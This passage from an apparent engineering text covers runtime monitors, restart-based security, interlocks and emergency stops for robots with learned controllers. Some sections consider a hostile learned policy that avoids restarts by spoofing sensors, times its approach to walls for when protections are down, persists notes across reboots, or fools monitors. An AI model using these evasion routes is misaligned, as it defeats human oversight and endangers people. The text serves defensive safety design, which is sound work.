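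The same reasoning covers anything that runs out, if the designer treats the remaining amount as part of the robot's state. For example, a drone whose fallback is to land, sinking at 2 m/s and drawing 200 W, needs 50 seconds and 10 kilojoules to land from 100 m. Suppose the monitor checks the battery every 10 seconds, and the learned controller can climb at 5 m/s while drawing 400 W. By the next check, the drone could have used 4 kilojoules and reached 150 m, where landing takes 15 kilojoules. The monitor must therefore order the landing when 19 kilojoules are left, almost twice what landing needs at the time of the check. If it checks every second, 10.9 kilojoules is enough.

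### Black-Box Simplex: a fallback that nobody has verified

Simplex normally needs a fallback that engineers have proved able to recover the plant from every state the learned controller may reach. For many machines no one knows how to produce such a proof. Sheikhi, Mehmood and colleagues, in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Multi-Agent CPS*, drop the requirement. Their fallback can be a neural network that is sometimes wrong, because the monitor checks each recovery plan before it might need it. One cycle goes as follows:

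1. The learned controller proposes its next command.
2. The fallback produces a candidate sequence that begins with this command and continues with a recovery manoeuvre.
3. The monitor simulates the sequence from the present state. If it is safe, the monitor stores it in place of the old one. If not, the monitor keeps the old one.
4. The first command of the stored sequence goes to the motors, and the monitor removes it from the list. It never removes the last command, which the motors repeat for as long as necessary.

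The monitor accepts a sequence of commands only if it is "permanently safe". This means the plant stays in a safe state at every later step, including while the last command repeats forever, under every disturbance the model allows.

Suppose the braking robot's steps each last 0.05 s and commands take effect immediately. The robot is 0.62 m from the wall, moving at 2 m/s. The candidate "drive on for one step, then brake" needs 0.6 m (0.1 m to drive and 0.5 m to brake), so the monitor stores it and the robot drives on. At 0.52 m, the controller again proposes to drive on. The new candidate would also need 0.6 m, so the monitor rejects it. The robot then carries out the rest of the stored sequence, "brake", and stops 0.02 m from the wall.

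The safety proof is a short induction. The system starts with a permanently safe sequence, and the monitor only ever replaces it with another one. If a check takes too long, the monitor can abandon it and safely continue with the stored sequence. If this happens often, the robot spends much of its time recovering, and Sheikhi and colleagues say the design then doesn't suit the system. In one of their simulations, 15 F-16 aircraft crossed a circle at once. When neural networks flew the aircraft directly, two collided. With the monitor, the aircraft stayed at least 1,500 feet apart and flew in a pattern like a roundabout.

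In this design, the learned controller and the fallback are both outside the trusted computing base, but the monitor does much more than compare a distance with a threshold. It contains a simulator with a model of the plant. If the model has the wrong mass for a loaded robot, the monitor will approve sequences that drive the robot into the wall. The model's data therefore need the same protection as the monitor's code.

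The stored sequence also needs protection, but it can't sit in read-only memory as an ordinary verified fallback can, because it changes many times a second. Before checking each candidate sequence, the monitor should copy it into memory that only the monitor can write to. Otherwise, the controlled system could submit a safe sequence and alter it after the check. The clock that advances the sequence also has to be right, because the robot travels an extra 0.1 m if it brakes one step late.

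The "forever" in the definition is a strict requirement. A drone that keeps repeating "hover" will eventually drain its battery and fall, so its sequence has to end with the drone on the ground, and the monitor's model has to include the battery.

### Restarting before there is time to do damage

None of this helps if the controlled system takes over the computer that runs the monitor and the fallback. On an inexpensive robot with one processor and no separation kernel, a flaw in the operating system could be enough. In *Restart-Based Security Mechanisms for Safety-Critical Embedded Systems*, Abdi, Chen and colleagues (2017) accept that this may happen. Their design restarts the computer before an intruder with full control of it has had time to damage the plant.

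The design relies on two facts. A restart that reloads all the software from protected storage removes whatever an intruder has put in memory. And physical systems have inertia, so even someone with complete control needs time to crash a robot or overheat a room. The cycle has five steps:

1. A small timer, separate from the main computer, triggers the computer's reset pin.
2. The computer reboots and loads its operating system and control programs from read-only memory.
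3. Every outside connection stays closed, apart from the sensors and motors. During this "secure execution interval" the fallback controls the plant, while another program works out how long the next restart can wait.
4. The program sends this time to the timer.
5. The connections open, the main controller replaces the fallback, and normal work continues until the timer fires.

The timer accepts one value after each restart and ignores everything else, so an intruder can't keep postponing the next restart by sending new values. In the prototype, the timer was a simple microcontroller on a development board. As Abdi and colleagues describe it, the board waits after each restart until a value arrives, so a computer that hangs during boot would never get another reset. A short default countdown would solve this.

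### Three conditions for the next restart

The program has to choose a delay δ that is safe even if an intruder takes over the moment the connections open. Let x be the present state, T_r the time a reboot takes, and T_α the time the fallback gets to bring the plant back under control. As before, C is the set of safe states and R the recoverable set. Let U be a controller that may send any command at all, and F the fallback. Finally, let Y be the set of all states the plant could be in after exactly δ + T_r under U. The conditions are:

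1. Under U, every state the plant can reach from x within δ + T_r is in C.
2. Under F, every state it can reach from Y within T_α is in C.
3. Under F, every state it can be in after exactly T_α, starting from Y, is in R.

The first condition means that the intruder cannot cause damage before the reboot is complete. It covers the reboot itself because the motors keep executing the last command they received, which the intruder may have chosen. The second condition means that the plant also stays safe while the fallback is regaining control. The third means that the fallback has regained control by the end of that time, and the definition of R guarantees that the plant stays safe afterwards.

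The last two conditions are separate, rather than a single requirement that the plant be recoverable when the reboot ends, because Abdi and colleagues compute R as an ellipsoid smaller than the full set of recoverable states, much like the one in the pendulum monitor that ran under CLARE. The two conditions allow for a plant that is outside the ellipsoid after a reboot but still recoverable.

For the braking robot, the worst command is full speed towards the nearest wall. Suppose that a reboot takes 0.39 s and that there are no other delays. From a distance D, the robot has to cover at most D − 0.5 m before the brakes engage, so

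δ = (D − 0.5)/2 − 0.39.

When the robot is 10 m from any wall, the next restart can be delayed by up to 4.36 s. Within 1.28 m of a wall, no delay is safe, and the fallback must keep control until it has moved the robot away. In a corridor 2 m wide, the robot is never more than 1 m from a wall, so the method does not work there at 2 m/s.

Real plants have no such simple formula. The program tries a value of δ, computes the reachable states for all possible commands, and increases δ if the conditions hold or decreases it if they don't. It then subtracts the search time from δ. If it finds no safe value, the fallback stays in control for another interval.

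### A laboratory helicopter and a warehouse heater

Abdi and colleagues applied the method to a laboratory model helicopter with two fans, which must not hit the surface beneath it, and to a simulated warehouse room, which must stay between 20 and 30 °C.

| | Helicopter | Warehouse |
|---|---|---|
| Longest safe time to the next restart | 1.23 s | 6,235 s (about 1 h 44 min) |
| Reboot time | 0.39 s, measured | 10 s, assumed |
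| Share of time the main controller is available | 64.3% | 99.9% |

The availability figures are averages weighted toward the states in which each plant would usually operate. For the warehouse, the longest window in the table would give 99.8%, so the reported figure looks slightly high. On the helicopter, the 0.39 s reboot takes up 24% of each cycle even at the longest window, and the interval with closed connections adds to that.

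The helicopter plots also include states in which the helicopter has not hit anything but the fallback may be unable to save it. When it is sinking at 0.3 radians per second, these states are at low elevations, because the fans are too weak to stop the descent in time.

The team then emulated four attacks, three on the real helicopter and one on the simulated warehouse. The malicious program was already on the computer and only had to become active, so the experiments tested recovery, not how hard it is to break in.

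- The first attack stopped the main controller at a random moment. The helicopter did not hit the surface.
- The second replaced the sensor readings inside the software with false ones. The helicopter stayed safe, but it made less progress the earlier the attack began.
- The third turned the fans off as soon as each secure interval ended. The helicopter still never hit the surface, but the computer spent most of its time rebooting or recovering, and the helicopter made no progress along its path.
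- In the warehouse, with 45 °C outside and 25 °C inside, the attack switched on both heaters immediately after the secure interval. The restart came before the room reached 30 °C, and the fallback brought the temperature back down.

The third result shows most clearly that the guarantee covers safety but not useful work. The helicopter experiments also depended on a trusted Linux PC, which passed the sensor readings and motor voltages between the control board and the helicopter. The reset pin restarted only the board, so an intruder on the PC would have survived every restart.

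### Other ways to schedule a restart

Restarting on a schedule wastes time when nothing is wrong. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* instead triggers a restart when a critical program has not finished within the longest time it should need without faults. This leaves enough time for the program to run again after the reboot and meet its deadline. The fallback runs first in every cycle and puts a safe command in the buffer for the motors. The monitor runs last and replaces this command only if the complex controller's command passes the check, so if anything hangs in between, the safe command remains. This is a good arrangement for any Simplex robot, but it assumes that faults only stop the monitor and the fallback from producing output and never change that output. A program that alters the fallback's output and lets it finish on time would not cause a restart.

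*A Timing-Based Framework for Designing Resilient Cyber-Physical Systems under Safety Constraint* (Al Maruf, Niu and colleagues, 2022) compares such designs by how long each one may leave a system corrupted or restarting. One of these, BFT++, runs several copies of the controller with internal differences, such as how they arrange memory. An attack that works on one copy should crash another, and the crash triggers the recovery. In the worst case, detection takes two control periods and repair takes two more, so a plant that can tolerate four periods of bad commands stays safe. For the braking robot, at one reading per 0.05 s, four periods would be 0.2 s, or 0.4 m of travel. *YOLO* doesn't need a crash to trigger recovery, because it resets the controller and varies its software every few seconds, relying on inertia to carry the plant through each reset.

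These designs also differ in what the motors do during a reboot. Al Maruf and colleagues model the command as zero, whereas the motors in Abdi's experiments held the last command. A zero command stops a helicopter's fans, but it is the better choice for a cart whose brakes engage when commands stop, even though the cart then brakes at every reboot.

A follow-up paper, *Preserving Physical Safety Under Cyber Attacks* (Abdi, Chen and colleagues, 2018), replaces the reboot with a trusted execution environment, which interrupts the main software at the scheduled time and runs the same checks. The region in which the helicopter could manoeuvre grew by 234%, and the controller kept its memory from one interval to the next. This approach requires a more expensive processor and a larger trusted computing base, because the code in the secure world has to stay intact for months, while a rebooted system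 only has to stay intact for one closed interval.

### A clean image and honest sensors

Restarting removes malicious code only if the stored copy of the software is free of it. Abdi and colleagues assume that the stored software may have bugs but contains no malicious code, and that nobody can change it while the system runs. They give an EEPROM chip as an example of suitable storage, and their prototype booted from flash memory. Software can normally rewrite both kinds, so a manufacturer has to disable writing in the circuit. Hounsinou, Banerjee and colleagues (2021), in *Work-in-Progress*, object that earlier restart designs could not stop an attacker from modifying the stored code so that the attack returns after each reboot. They propose secure boot, in which the computer verifies the software before running it.

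NASA's Core Flight System, which has flown on more than 40 missions, falls well short of these assumptions. Vanlyssel, Roman and colleagues (2026) found in *Trust Without Boundaries* that it loads every program named in a startup script without any cryptographic check, and that all of them share one memory space. If a compromised program can change the script or one of the listed files, each restart will load the change again.

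Secure boot verifies where the software came from, but not whether it is harmless. *From bits to atoms* similarly notes that checking firmware with a trusted chip doesn't prove that the chips themselves are free of malicious changes.

Read-only storage also makes updates difficult. In the 2018 version, someone has to go to the machine and install a new image while it is switched off. *CyFence* (2025) suggests using two controllers, a complex one that is connected and updatable and a second one, used only for recovery, that no attacker can reach. This works well if the machine stays the same. But if the manufacturer fits a heavier gripper, the recovery controller can't be updated remotely, so it will keep using the old braking rate until a technician visits each robot.

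A restart also does not correct false sensor readings that originate outside the computer. Abdi and colleagues assume that the sensors are correct and exclude jamming. Their design tolerates an intruder who falsifies readings inside the software, because the next reboot removes the falsification. But if the range sensor itself reads 0.3 m too long, the program schedules the next restart 0.15 s too late, and the robot can hit the wall as hard as it did with the same error under an ordinary monitor. The sensors, cameras and motor drives may also contain small computers with settings that survive a reboot of the main one. The boot software should rewrite those settings at every boot.

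### When the stored policy is the problem

The remaining assumption is that attacks come from outside. Abdi and colleagues trust all software on the computer as long as the network, serial and debugging connections are closed. This is sensible for malware that arrives over a network, because the reboot removes it and it can't return until the connections open. But a learned controller is part of the stored image. If it learned in training to hide a hand from the camera or drive too fast near people, the restart reloads that behaviour from read-only memory even with the connections closed.

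Restarting also loses its second benefit, which is delaying the attacker. An outside attacker has to break in again after each reboot, and the prototype shuffled the order and timing of its programs to slow this down. A stored policy, like the third emulated attack, is active from the start of every cycle, so a robot with such a policy may stay safe without ever finishing a job.

The system can still be safe as long as the learned controller does not run during the closed interval. The three conditions already allow for any command from the moment the connections open, so it doesn't matter whether the commands come from an intruder or from the manufacturer's own neural network. The fallback and the scheduling program must run undisturbed until they have set the timer, and in the 2017 design the main controller starts only after that. Starting a large neural network earlier, to allow for its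 loading time, would mean running an untrusted program during the only interval that must be free of untrusted code. The order of startup therefore matters more for a learned controller than closing the connections.

This also helps with updates. Since the conditions treat the main controller as hostile, its weights can be kept in ordinary writable storage, and the manufacturer can retrain it as often as necessary. Only the boot code, the fallback, the scheduling program and its model of the plant have to be read-only. The computer must not open the weights file until the timer is set, because a damaged file could exploit a bug in the program that reads it.

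Restarting a policy that learns on the robot, or a language-model agent, also erases whatever it has learned or planned since the last boot, unless it can save this elsewhere. An agent that can write notes to a disk or a fleet server can read them after the reboot and continue.

A restart resets only the software. The battery is still drained, the brakes are still hot, and the robot is still at the end of the dead-end aisle. A policy can therefore disable the fallback over many cycles by weakening it a little in each one, unless the state x in the three conditions includes charge and brake condition. Restarts can also fail. A robot that restarts every 5 seconds does so 17,280 times a day, so if one boot in a million hangs, there is a 1.7% chance each day that the fallback does not return on time.

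A policy that learns while restarts are in use has an incentive to avoid them, as it would with takeovers. This incentive is partly helpful, because the time between restarts is longest when the plant is far from danger, so a policy could gain working time by keeping away from walls. But it could also gain time by making the walls look further away, so the incentive is helpful only if the policy can't influence the sensors.

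Each restart erases the main computer's memory, so the monitor can't keep its count of takeovers there. The timer board keeps running, though, and can measure how long after each reset it receives the next restart time. A long gap means that the fallback needed extra time to bring the plant back to a safe state. After several long gaps in a row, the board could set a signal that the boot software reads before it starts the learned controller. The boot software would then leave the fallback in charge until a person has replaced the controller's policy.

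## Independent hardware interlocks and protection systems

The timer board that restarts the computer in Abdi's design is hard to tamper with because it ignores almost everything the computer sends. Engineers of reactors, refineries and cars have used the same idea for decades, often in the form of interlocks. An interlock is a device, independent of the controller, that blocks or stops an action when a set condition is not met. In a microwave oven, for example, opening the door opens switches that cut power to the part that produces the microwaves, so the heating stops even if the timer program is still counting down.

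A programmer could get the same result in ordinary use by adding a line to the timer program to turn off the heating when the door is open, but that line would be a monitor inside the controller. An engineer can tell it from an interlock by imagining that all of the controller's software has been replaced with the worst possible program. The replacement would remove the added line, but the door switches would still work.

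A separate computer can pass this test too, as the monitoring chip in System-Level Simplex does, so an interlock may contain software. But most interlocks are much simpler than a runtime monitor. They only withhold something the action needs, such as power, when a measurement crosses a limit. They have no model of the robot and never drive it.

### Separating protection from control in nuclear plants

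A nuclear power plant has a control system, which keeps power, pressure and temperature near the values the operators want, and a protection system, which acts only when a measurement crosses a set limit. The protection system then shuts the reactor down, usually by driving neutron-absorbing rods into the core.

Criterion 24 in Appendix A to Part 50 of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's (NRC) regulations requires a nuclear plant's protection system to be separated from its control system. If any one part of the control system fails, or any one part shared by both systems fails or is out of service, the remaining equipment must still meet every requirement for a protection system. Designers must also limit the connections between the two systems so that they do not significantly impair safety.

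Criterion 24 is stricter than it looks, because one of those requirements (Criterion 21) is that no single failure may disable the protection. Suppose a plant has three pressure sensors, and the protection system shuts the reactor down when two of them read high. The control system also uses the first sensor. If that sensor sticks at a low reading, the control system raises the pressure to correct it. This one fault both causes the danger and disables one of the three sensors that should detect it. The other two can still trigger a shutdown, but only if both work. One more failure would disable the protection, so the design violates Criterion 24. Adding a fourth sensor or giving the control system its own sensor would fix this.

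A robot has the same flaw if its learned controller steers by the range sensor that the monitor uses, because one false reading can send the robot towards a wall and hide the wall from the monitor. A designer who followed the nuclear rule would assume that every shared sensor had already failed, then check that the remaining sensors would be enough if one more failed.

Under other criteria in the appendix, the protection system should use diverse designs or operating principles where practical, so that one cause doesn't disable every channel. It must also go to a safe state if it loses power or someone disconnects it.

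Criterion 25 requires the protection system to cope with any single malfunction of the equipment that controls the nuclear reaction, such as an accidental withdrawal of control rods. This requirement is too weak for a robot with a learned controller, because the controller can issue any sequence of commands. The designer has to assume the worst sequence, just as the calculation for the reaction delay assumes the worst command.

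### Messages into a safety channel

In older plants, an isolation device could pass a measurement from the protection system to the control system while stopping electrical faults from travelling back. Digital messages are harder to isolate because a protection computer has to read each one it receives. A badly formed message might crash the computer, which may also stall if it waits for a reply that never comes. An NRC-sponsored report on computers in nuclear plants therefore sorts systems into classes by their importance to safety and restricts communication between the classes.

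The same restriction makes sense for a robot. The monitor can send its readings and decisions to the learned controller, but it should never need a reply to function.

*RIL-1101*, an NRC research document on analysing hazards in digital systems, explains that dependencies in these systems are less obvious than connections made of wires and pipes. If nobody recognises them, they can reduce the benefit of redundant, physically separated parts. A robot's monitor and learned controller, for example, might run on separate boards but get the time from the same clock server.

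The NRC does not require full separation at every facility. Its guidance for smaller facilities, such as research reactors, starts from the principle that most of them can pose an acceptably small risk without separating the protection system from other subsystems. A light robot vacuum cleaner is similar, because a separate protection system would have little harm to prevent.

### Safety instrumented systems

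Refineries and chemical plants call their protection a safety instrumented system. It consists of sensors, a logic controller and the valves or switches that stop the process. The main standard is IEC 61511, the process-industry counterpart of the general standard IEC 61508. IEC 61511 grades each safety function by how often it may fail when called on. At the third of four levels, a rarely used function may fail on at most 1 in 1,000 demands.

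*TRISIS Malware* (2017), a report by the industrial security company Dragos, describes how safety controllers achieve this reliability. The controllers use error-correcting memory and redundant parts, and their output circuits can go to a known safe state if the main processors fail. Schneider Electric's Triconex, for example, has three processors that run the same logic and vote on every output. If one disagrees with the other two, the controller takes it out of service.

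Plants are often less careful about keeping these controllers separate from ordinary control. Many put both on the same network, which saves wiring, puts safety data on the operators' normal screens and lets the two systems share sensor readings. But an intruder on that network can reach the safety controller directly. Dragos describes safer layouts, including a firewall that only lets the control system read safety data, a one-way link and a completely separate network. With the firewall, an engineer has to walk to the safety workstation to change the safety program. This is a minor inconvenience, because safety programs change much less often than control programs.

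### E-Gas, the engine monitor that sends questions

A car's engine computer has to be cheap, so carmakers prefer not to fit a second full-sized processor just to check the first. A working group of the German car industry association, the VDA, developed a design called E-Gas that needs only a small additional chip. Texas Instruments (2022) describes it as a well-trusted architecture with three levels:

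1. Level 1 computes the engine's commands, such as how far to open the throttle.
2. Level 2 checks level 1. It calculates the most torque (turning force) that the driver could be requesting and compares this with the torque the engine is producing.
3. Level 3 checks the processor that runs the other two levels, with the help of the separate chip.

The chip regularly sends the processor a number. The processor uses it in a set of test calculations and has to return the right answer within a time window. An answer that arrives too early also counts as wrong. After several wrong answers, the chip disables the circuit that drives the throttle, and springs return the throttle to a nearly closed position. The numbers vary, so a processor that keeps repeating an old answer soon fails the test.

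If the chip sent a question every 20 milliseconds and acted after three wrong answers, a faulty processor could stay in control for about 60 milliseconds. The designer would have to allow for the 12 cm that the braking robot would travel in that time.

nvdungx, a blog on automotive software, notes that E-Gas also requires a test of the shut-off path each time the car starts. Without such tests, a rarely used interlock could have failed years ago without anyone noticing.

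E-Gas can cut the throttle even when a fault is uncertain, because losing engine power is usually much less dangerous than unwanted acceleration. *E-gas Monitoring Concept* (2019) assigns a safety rating only to the goal of preventing unintended acceleration. For missing acceleration, and for unintended or missing deceleration, it treats ordinary quality management as enough. The designer of a balancing robot can't simply copy this reaction.

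The E-Gas chip protects well against faults. In the Toyota dispute, the plaintiffs' expert said one task ran both the throttle function and many of its fail-safes. The chip should catch the loss of such a task, provided the answers depend on the level 2 checks still running.

The question-and-answer check is much weaker against tampering. A correct answer shows that the processor can still do the test calculations, but not that the rest of its software is unaltered. A hostile program that controlled the processor could answer every question on time, skip the level 2 checks and send any throttle command it liked. The timing messages in S3A had a similar weakness. To stop such a program, the chip would need its own measurement of a physical quantity, such as wheel speed, and its own limit on that quantity.

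### How much two protections are worth

Suppose the braking robot has two protections, either of which can stop it before the wall, and each fails once in 1,000 demands. If the failures are independent, both fail together once in a million demands (1,000 × 1,000).

Real protections share some causes of failure. They may have the same power supply, the same technician may have adjusted both incorrectly, or both may rely on the same brakes. If p is the probability that one protection fails and β is the share of its failures that also disable the other, the probability that both fail is

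P = βp + ((1 − β)p)².

With p = 0.001 and β = 5%, the first term is 0.00005 and the second is about 0.0000009. The total is about 5 in 100,000, roughly 51 times what it would be if the failures were independent. If the robot needs one of these protections 100 times a day, they would fail together almost twice a year, compared with about once in 27 years for independent protections.

Nearly all the risk comes from the first term, so a third protection with the same shared weakness would lower the total by less than 2%, whereas halving β would almost halve it. As with sensors, adding a different kind of protection helps more than adding a copy. For example, a range sensor that triggers the normal brakes pairs well with a bumper switch that triggers a separate spring-loaded brake, though the bumper helps only at speeds where touching the wall does no harm.

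Shared failures are rare, so manufacturers seldom have enough data to measure β and usually have to estimate it. The NRC avoids part of this problem by defining a "single failure" to include multiple failures that result from one occurrence. Protection channels that one event can disable together therefore break the single-failure rule, however reliable each channel is. But the appendix containing this definition also lists "systematic, nonrandom, concurrent failures" of redundant parts among the matters for which requirements are not yet suitably defined.

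### Why these figures do not cover tampering

A failure rate of 1 in 1,000 demands holds only if demands occur independently of whether the protection is working. A learned controller can break that independence because it decides where the robot goes, which affects when demands occur.

Suppose each of the two protections is out of action 0.1% of the time, at random and independently of the other. Both are then out together for about 32 seconds a year. A robot that approaches walls at random moments would almost never do so in those seconds. But a controller that can read the protections' status messages could wait until both are out before approaching a wall, so both would be certain to fail.

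Tampering also raises β. Two protections with identical software might rarely suffer the same random fault, but a flaw that works against one will usually work against the other, so β is close to 1. Once the controlled system finds a method that works, it can use it repeatedly until somebody removes the flaw, rather than succeeding only once in 1,000 attempts.

Engineers can assess faults by estimating how often two protections fail together, but for tampering it is more useful to check whether the controlled system can reach any single thing that would disable both. If it can, the product of their failure rates is not a useful measure of the risk.

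### The Therac-25 accidents

The Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine made by Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), gave six patients massive overdoses between June 1985 and January 1987, killing some of them (Leveson and Turner, 1993, *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents*). There was never an official investigation (Leveson, *Medical Devices*), so the public record of the software's development is incomplete.

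The machine could treat patients with electrons or X-rays. For electrons, magnets spread out a weak beam. For X-rays, a much stronger beam struck a target to produce them. A turntable moved the right equipment into place. The danger was that the strong beam would fire without the right equipment in its path.

The Therac-6 and Therac-20 used software mainly for convenience. According to *System Safety*, their successor, the Therac-25, was completely software-controlled and lacked many of their hardware interlocks. Software also did most of the safety checking.

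The best evidence that the interlocks mattered comes from the Therac-20. It contained the same software error that Leveson and Turner connect with the deaths at a clinic in Tyler, Texas, but its hardware interlocks limited the consequences. This comparison is close to a natural experiment, although the Therac-20 and the Therac-25 used at Tyler differed in other ways.

One of the software checks, which verified the turntable's position, ran only when a counter was not zero. The counter could hold only 256 values, so it returned to zero on every 256th pass, and the program skipped the check. A switch wired to the turntable would not have depended on that counter.

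AECL also relied on a safety estimate that left out the software. After an accident in Hamilton, Ontario, investigators assumed that a small switch had failed, although engineers could not reproduce the failure. AECL changed the switch arrangement and claimed that safety had improved by five orders of magnitude, but four more overdoses followed. Leveson and Turner suggest that AECL may have reached this figure by combining the switch's failure probability with those of the other interlocks. The machine's first safety analysis had not covered software either.

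The machine itself could not detect an overdose because the unspread beam overloaded the ion chambers that measured the dose, making them indicate a low dose. This was a failure of condition 4, and a hardware interlock connected to the same chambers would have received the same false reading.

In February 1987, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) declared the machine defective, told AECL that software corrections were not enough, and asked for a hardware interlock on the turntable. AECL's corrections eventually also included a circuit that stops the beam after one pulse if it detects an unsafe level of radiation. An FDA official later wrote that nobody could be certain of having found every software problem, but that he was confident the new hardware and software protections would prevent catastrophic results. An interlock is useful because its designers don't have to find every error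 in the controller.

Engineers still have to design the interlock correctly. The FDA found that AECL's description of the Therac-25's turntable circuit had confused high and low signals. It also asked about the software portion of the single-pulse shutdown, so even this "hardware" protection apparently contained some software. Leveson's *The Therac-25*, a retrospective written 30 years after the accidents, warns that software often controls the hardware backups that remain in use.

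The Therac-20 also shows that an interlock can make bad software look safe by preventing accidents without anyone noticing. If a manufacturer tests a robot's learned controller for a year behind speed and force interlocks and nobody is injured, that is weak evidence of how the controller would behave without them. The manufacturer should therefore log every time an interlock acts, and count any stop that the controller should have made unnecessary as a controller failure.

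### TRITON, an attack on the protection system itself

In August 2017, malware called TRITON or TRISIS reached Triconex safety controllers at a petrochemical refinery in Saudi Arabia. It was the first publicly reported malware aimed at a safety instrumented system. *Cyber Risk to Mission Case Study* (Jeffries, Saravia and colleagues, 2022) reviews the incident. MITRE, a non-profit research organisation, produced the study under a US Defense Department contract, but it does not represent an official government position.

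The malware tried to reprogram the safety controller, which could have let the plant keep running in a dangerous state. But the controller's code failed a check, so the controller shut the process down safely. The plant lost production and money, and the investigation that followed uncovered the malware.

The plant's primary support team for the safety system did not at first recognise the failures as an attack. The company called in security specialists only after repeated failures.

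In 2018, the security company Mandiant concluded with high confidence that a Russian research institute had developed the malware. The US Treasury sanctioned the institute in 2020, and in 2022 the Justice Department unsealed an indictment charging a programmer who worked there. Jeffries and colleagues found no public source that confidently identified the plant's owner.

Dragos wrote in December 2017 that the malware used no inherent vulnerability in the manufacturer's products. Five years later, with more analyses available, Jeffries and colleagues reported that it exploited a previously unknown flaw in the controller's firmware. The later account is probably right, since the manufacturer had by then disclosed the flaw.

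The safety network was not properly separated from the rest of the plant, so an intruder who entered through the company's office network could eventually reach the controller. The controller had a physical key switch that could block changes to its program, but the key was in the "program" position while the plant was running. Dragos judged that the "run" position would have made manipulation much less likely.

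The three voting processors could not make up for this. Voting works when a random fault affects only one processor. If someone loads the same altered logic into all three, their outputs match. This is the case where β is close to 1.

The safe shutdown is a good reason to build controllers that stop when a check of their own code fails, but it is weak evidence that this protection will be enough next time. Jeffries and colleagues believe the attackers did not intend to fail and are probably working on a better attempt. They recommend layers that do not depend on a programmable controller, such as pressure relief valves, and note that safety logic made of relays carries less risk from cyberattack. A spring-loaded relief valve opens at a pressure set by its spring, which an attacker cannot change by sending a message.

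A robot maker can improve on the key switch by making it also cut power to the motors in the "program" position, so that nobody can leave it there and keep using the robot. This would be impractical at a refinery, where stopping is expensive, but a robot can usually stand still while a technician updates it.

When a safety controller halts a warehouse robot, a technician may assume an ordinary fault, as the refinery's support team first did, and just reset the robot. After repeated unexplained stops, someone should compare the safety controller's program with a trusted copy before the robot goes back to work.

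### What a simple interlock can check

Simple interlocks are limited because they measure only one or two quantities, while much of the harm a capable robot could do depends on context.

| Interlock | What it measures | What it limits | What it still allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | Speed of a wheel or joint | Violent collisions | Slow crushing |
| Force | Contact force at a bumper or joint | Crushing | A cut from a sharp tool at low force |
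| Zone | Whether someone has crossed a light curtain | Contact with a person who enters | An object thrown out of the zone |
| Door | Whether the gate of a robot cell is closed | Motion while the gate is open | Motion with a person shut inside |

No device in the table can detect whether a pill is right for a patient, whether a box contains glass, or whether a person wants help, so a hospital robot could deliver the wrong medicine while moving at a safe speed.

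An interlock can limit the damage from a mistake without recognising the mistake. A 50 kg robot moving at 2 m/s has 100 joules of kinetic energy. At 0.5 m/s it has about 6 joules, whether it hits someone because of a bad camera image, a training error or a deliberate choice. A speed interlock with its own sensor also gives the arm in the earlier example less to gain from blocking the camera's view of a hand with its elbow, because the limit applies whether or not the camera can see the hand.

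Fixed speed limits make a robot slow even when nobody is near. A designer can reduce this slowness by combining conditions, for example by allowing 2 m/s when no one is within 3 m and 0.5 m/s otherwise. A few relays and a certified scanner can enforce these limits. But each exception the designer adds, such as for heavy loads, narrow corridors or people who work there every day, needs another measurement and more logic. With enough exceptions, the interlock becomes a complex monitor and has all the same weaknesses.

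It is usually better to keep the interlock crude and handle exceptions in a separate monitor. The monitor can use camera images and a neural network to detect hands, and it can slow the robot long before the interlock has to act. If the monitor makes a mistake or the learned controller fools it, the interlock still limits the robot's speed and force. The designer should therefore set the interlock's limits according to how much harm would be tolerable without the monitor.

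Some harms take judgement to recognise but depend on a simple physical condition that an interlock can control. The hospital robot can't give a patient the wrong pill while the medicine drawer is locked, and only a nurse's badge opens the drawer. The lock checks only the badge, so the nurse has to check the medicine. The lock's wiring must not pass through the robot's main computer. The nurse should get the prescription from the hospital's own records, because a language-model agent on the robot could display the wrong one.

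## Emergency stops and power cutoffs

An interlock stops a robot when a measurement crosses a limit, whereas an emergency stop does so when a person presses a button. The button can protect against harm when everything else has failed only if it works without help from the controlled system and the robot is safe once it has stopped. People tend to think of it as this last protection because a person can recognise harms that no simple sensor measures.

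### Three ways to stop a motor

The electrical standard for machines, IEC 60204-1, defines three stop categories, which differ in how much of the machine has to keep working after the stop begins. Universal Robots' *Stop Categories* summarises them for the company's robot arms.

| Category | What happens | What has to keep working |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The motors lose power immediately | The cutoff and the mechanical brakes |
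| 1 | The motors bring the robot to rest, then lose power | The motor drives until the robot is at rest, then the cutoff and brakes |
| 2 | The motors bring the robot to rest and keep their power | The motor drives, for as long as the robot stands there |

A category 0 stop relies on the fewest parts but is also the roughest. According to Universal Robots' *Glossary*, each joint brakes as fast as it can, so the arm may leave its programmed path. In a category 1 stop, the arm stays on its path. Control Design's *How machines stop in emergency situations* recommends category 1 for machines with high inertia, where an immediate stop could hurt people or damage the machine. It also notes that an emergency stop is never category 2.

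A category 1 stop has a weakness if the designer doesn't trust the controller, because the motors keep power while they brake the robot. An ABB manual, reproduced in ManualsLib's *Protective stop and emergency stop*, describes a category 1 stop that cuts motor power after about one second. Suppose the braking robot from the earlier examples had a stop like this, and the learned controller's computer still set the motor speed during that second. The robot could drive another 2 m at full speed after someone pressed the button, and then need 0.5 m to brake.

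To prevent this, the motor drive should do the braking itself and compare the measured speed with a planned curve. If the speed has not begun to fall after 0.1 s, the drive cuts the power and the mechanical brakes engage. The robot then travels 0.7 m in total instead of 2.5 m.

### From the button to the motor

A typical emergency-stop button has two electrical contacts, each in its own circuit. Both circuits carry current while the robot is allowed to run. Pressing the button forces both contacts open, the current stops, and a safety relay cuts the power to the motors. One open circuit is enough, so the stop still works if the other contact has welded shut. A broken wire also opens a circuit and stops the robot. The relay compares the two circuits and prevents a restart if only one of them opened. Without this check, a welded contact could go unnoticed until the other failed too.

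The relay can disconnect the motor drives from their power supply or trigger a function inside them called safe torque off. A drive turns a motor by switching transistors on and off in a precise sequence. Safe torque off blocks the switching signals, so the drive can't power the motor, whatever speed command the software sends.

Schneider Electric's *Definitions* explains that this achieves a category 0 stop without interrupting the supply voltage, which saves money and reacts faster. But it also warns that the function exists to prevent an unintended start, not to stop a moving motor. The motor coasts, and an outside force such as gravity can keep it moving. If rolling resistance slows the braking robot by only 0.2 m/s², it will coast for

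2² / (2 × 0.2) = 10 m.

The robot therefore needs brakes that work without power. In a spring-applied brake, springs push the brake pads into contact and an electromagnet holds them apart while the robot drives. When the current stops, the springs close the brake.

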